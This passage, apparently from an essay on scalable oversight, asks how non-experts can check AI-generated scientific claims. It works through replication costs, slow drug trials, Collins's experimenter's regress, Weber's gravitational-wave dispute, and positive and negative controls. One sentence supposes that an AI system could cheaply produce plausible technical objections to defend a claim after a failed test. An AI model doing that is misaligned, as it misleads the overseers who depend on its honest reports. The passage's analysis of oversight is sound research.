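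The Brazilian Reproducibility Initiative instead selected experiments from published Brazilian studies that used one of three common laboratory methods, and dozens of laboratories across the country repeated them. The project began in 2018 and published its results in 2025 in *Estimating the replicability of Brazilian biomedical science*. Between 15% and 45% of 47 experiments replicated, depending on the criterion, and the original effects were on average about 60% larger than the replicated ones.

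These rates describe human research in particular fields, and an AI system's claims could be more or less reliable. But the rates show that publication in a respected journal leaves a lot of doubt about a laboratory result. At $53,000 each, the 30 successful replications in the earlier sampling calculation would cost about $1.6 million and still leave open a failure rate of up to 10%. Lowering that limit to 1% would cost nearly $16 million.

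Some tests are far cheaper. Adaptyv, the outside company that measured many of Claude's protein designs, uses automated equipment to run the same few experiments repeatedly, and it released the protein sequences and measurements for others to examine. Binding suits automation because one standard test covers thousands of designs, whereas most of the cancer experiments needed their own cells, animals and procedures.

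#### The wait for a clinical answer

Drug trials are slower still. Rentosertib, a drug for a disease that scars the lungs, is among the most advanced results of AI drug discovery. Insilico Medicine began the programme around 2019 and used AI to choose the protein that the drug blocks and to design the molecule. In a trial of 71 patients, reported in *Nature Medicine* in 2025, those on the highest dose could breathe out an average of 98 millilitres more air after 12 weeks than at the start, while those on a placebo could breathe out 20 millilitres less. The trial mainly tested safety, and the groups were so small that the uncertainty ranges for the two figures overlapped.

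A larger trial has to settle whether the drug works. The company announced in *Insilico Medicine Doses First Patient in GENESIS-IPF-3* (2026) that this trial had treated its first patient in September 2026. The lead investigator expects approval to take another three to four years if all goes well, so the answer would come about a decade after the original idea.

An AI company releases several new models a year, so by the time a trial ends, its result describes a system that nobody uses any more. A developer training a model on such trials would get very few results, and only after long delays. Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design* says that most recent AI discoveries have come in areas where verification is fairly fast, which is unsurprising given these delays. The record of AI successes is therefore mostly evidence about the claims that were easiest to check.

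### Whether an experiment replaces the expert

Experiments can replace some of the expertise that oversight needs, but not all of it, so money is not the only scarce resource. A judge who cannot follow an AI system's reasoning can still ask for a prediction, pay a laboratory to test it and look at the result. A measurement of whether a protein binds will be the same whether the system reasoned well, reasoned badly or guessed.

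In *Changing Order* (1985), the sociologist of science Collins described the main difficulty, which he called the *experimenter's regress*. To know whether an experiment gave the right result, one has to know whether the experimenters did it properly. This is easy to judge for a well-understood effect, because a competent experiment is one that finds it. For a new effect, nobody yet knows what a competent experiment should find, so nobody can tell whether the experimenters did it properly without already knowing the result they were trying to establish.

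Collins's example was the search for gravitational waves, faint ripples in space that Einstein's theory predicts. In 1969 the physicist Joseph Weber announced that he had detected them with large aluminium bars. Other physicists built their own detectors and found nothing. The data alone did not show which detectors worked, so Weber's defenders could argue that the new ones were not good enough, while his critics could argue that there was nothing to find.

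#### Why failures are hard to read

This matters more for failed replications than for successful ones. Suppose a claim is as likely to be true as false, and a competent laboratory would find the effect 90% of the time if it is real and 5% of the time if it isn't. If the laboratory finds nothing, the chance that the claim is true falls to about 10%. Now suppose that half of all attempts go wrong in a way that hides any effect. A failed replication then leaves a 36% chance that the claim is true. A successful replication leaves a 95% chance that the claim is true in both cases, because an attempt that goes wrong in this way never produces a success.

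A judge who could tell the botched attempts from the good ones could get back to 10%, but that usually takes someone who knows the technique, and the problem can be subtle. *Sorting Out the FACS* (Hines et al., 2014) describes two experienced laboratories, in Berkeley and Boston, that were collaborating on breast tissue and could not get matching results from the same kind of sample. They took more than a year to find the cause. One team had stirred the tissue vigorously to separate the cells while the other had rocked it gently, and neither would have thought to mention it.

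*Challenges for assessing replicability in preclinical cancer biology* (Errington, Denis and colleagues, 2021) reports that none of the 193 experiments in the cancer project was described in enough detail in its paper to be repeated without asking the original authors. For about a third of the experiments, those authors gave no help or did not reply. Once laboratory work began, two-thirds of the agreed protocols needed changes, and anyone who doubted a negative result could point to those changes. When a replication of Erkki Ruoslahti's work on a tumour-penetrating peptide found no effect in 2017, he objected that other laboratories had already confirmed his finding, and a non-expert has no good way to judge an objection like that.

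AI-generated claims might do better in this respect, since an automated system can log every step it takes. But if the system only proposed the experiment, its log would not include what the laboratory staff did by hand. To defend its claim, an AI system could also produce a plausible technical objection to any failed test with almost no effort.

#### Testing the test

Franklin (1994) argued in *How to Avoid the Experimenters' Regress* that physicists had good reasons to reject Weber's claim despite the regress. They fed artificial pulses of known energy into the detectors and found that the critics' method of analysing the data detected them better than Weber's did. They also found plain mistakes in Weber's work. For example, he had reported matching signals from his detector and another team's, but the two recordings used different time zones, so he had compared moments about four hours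 apart.

Collins replied that artificial pulses are a fair test only if real gravitational waves would affect the detector in the same way, which is a judgement about physics. He is right, but this seems a much smaller judgement than the original one, and physicists on both sides could examine it. Later gravitational-wave teams made such tests routine. In 2010 a few members of the LIGO collaboration secretly added a fake signal to its data. Their colleagues found it and had drafted a paper before learning that it was a test.

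Laboratories do something similar with positive controls, which are samples that should show the effect, and negative controls, which shouldn't. If a protein known to bind fails to bind, the laboratory discards that run instead of counting it against the new design. A non-expert can check whether the controls behaved as expected and whether the result crossed a threshold fixed in advance. In the calculation above, a positive control that exposed every botched attempt would bring the chance after a failure back to 10%.

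An expert still has to choose the controls. A-Lab's software might have performed well on known, ordered crystals and still misread disordered ones. The right control would have been a disordered compound whose X-ray pattern nearly matched that of an ordered one, and only someone who already suspected the problem would have thought to include it. An expert also has to judge whether the test addresses the claim at all, for example whether debris uptake in a dish is evidence about sight in a patient.

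Experts can set up a routine test once and use it to check thousands of claims, just as one rubric can be used to grade many answers to the same question. A laboratory that measures protein binding all day needs a specialist to set up the test and deal with odd results, but the judge who reads the report needs much less expertise. This approach saves the least expert time on the most original claims. Nobody has a standard test for what ART does, and the few people who already study such enzymes, including Mestre, are best placed to design one.
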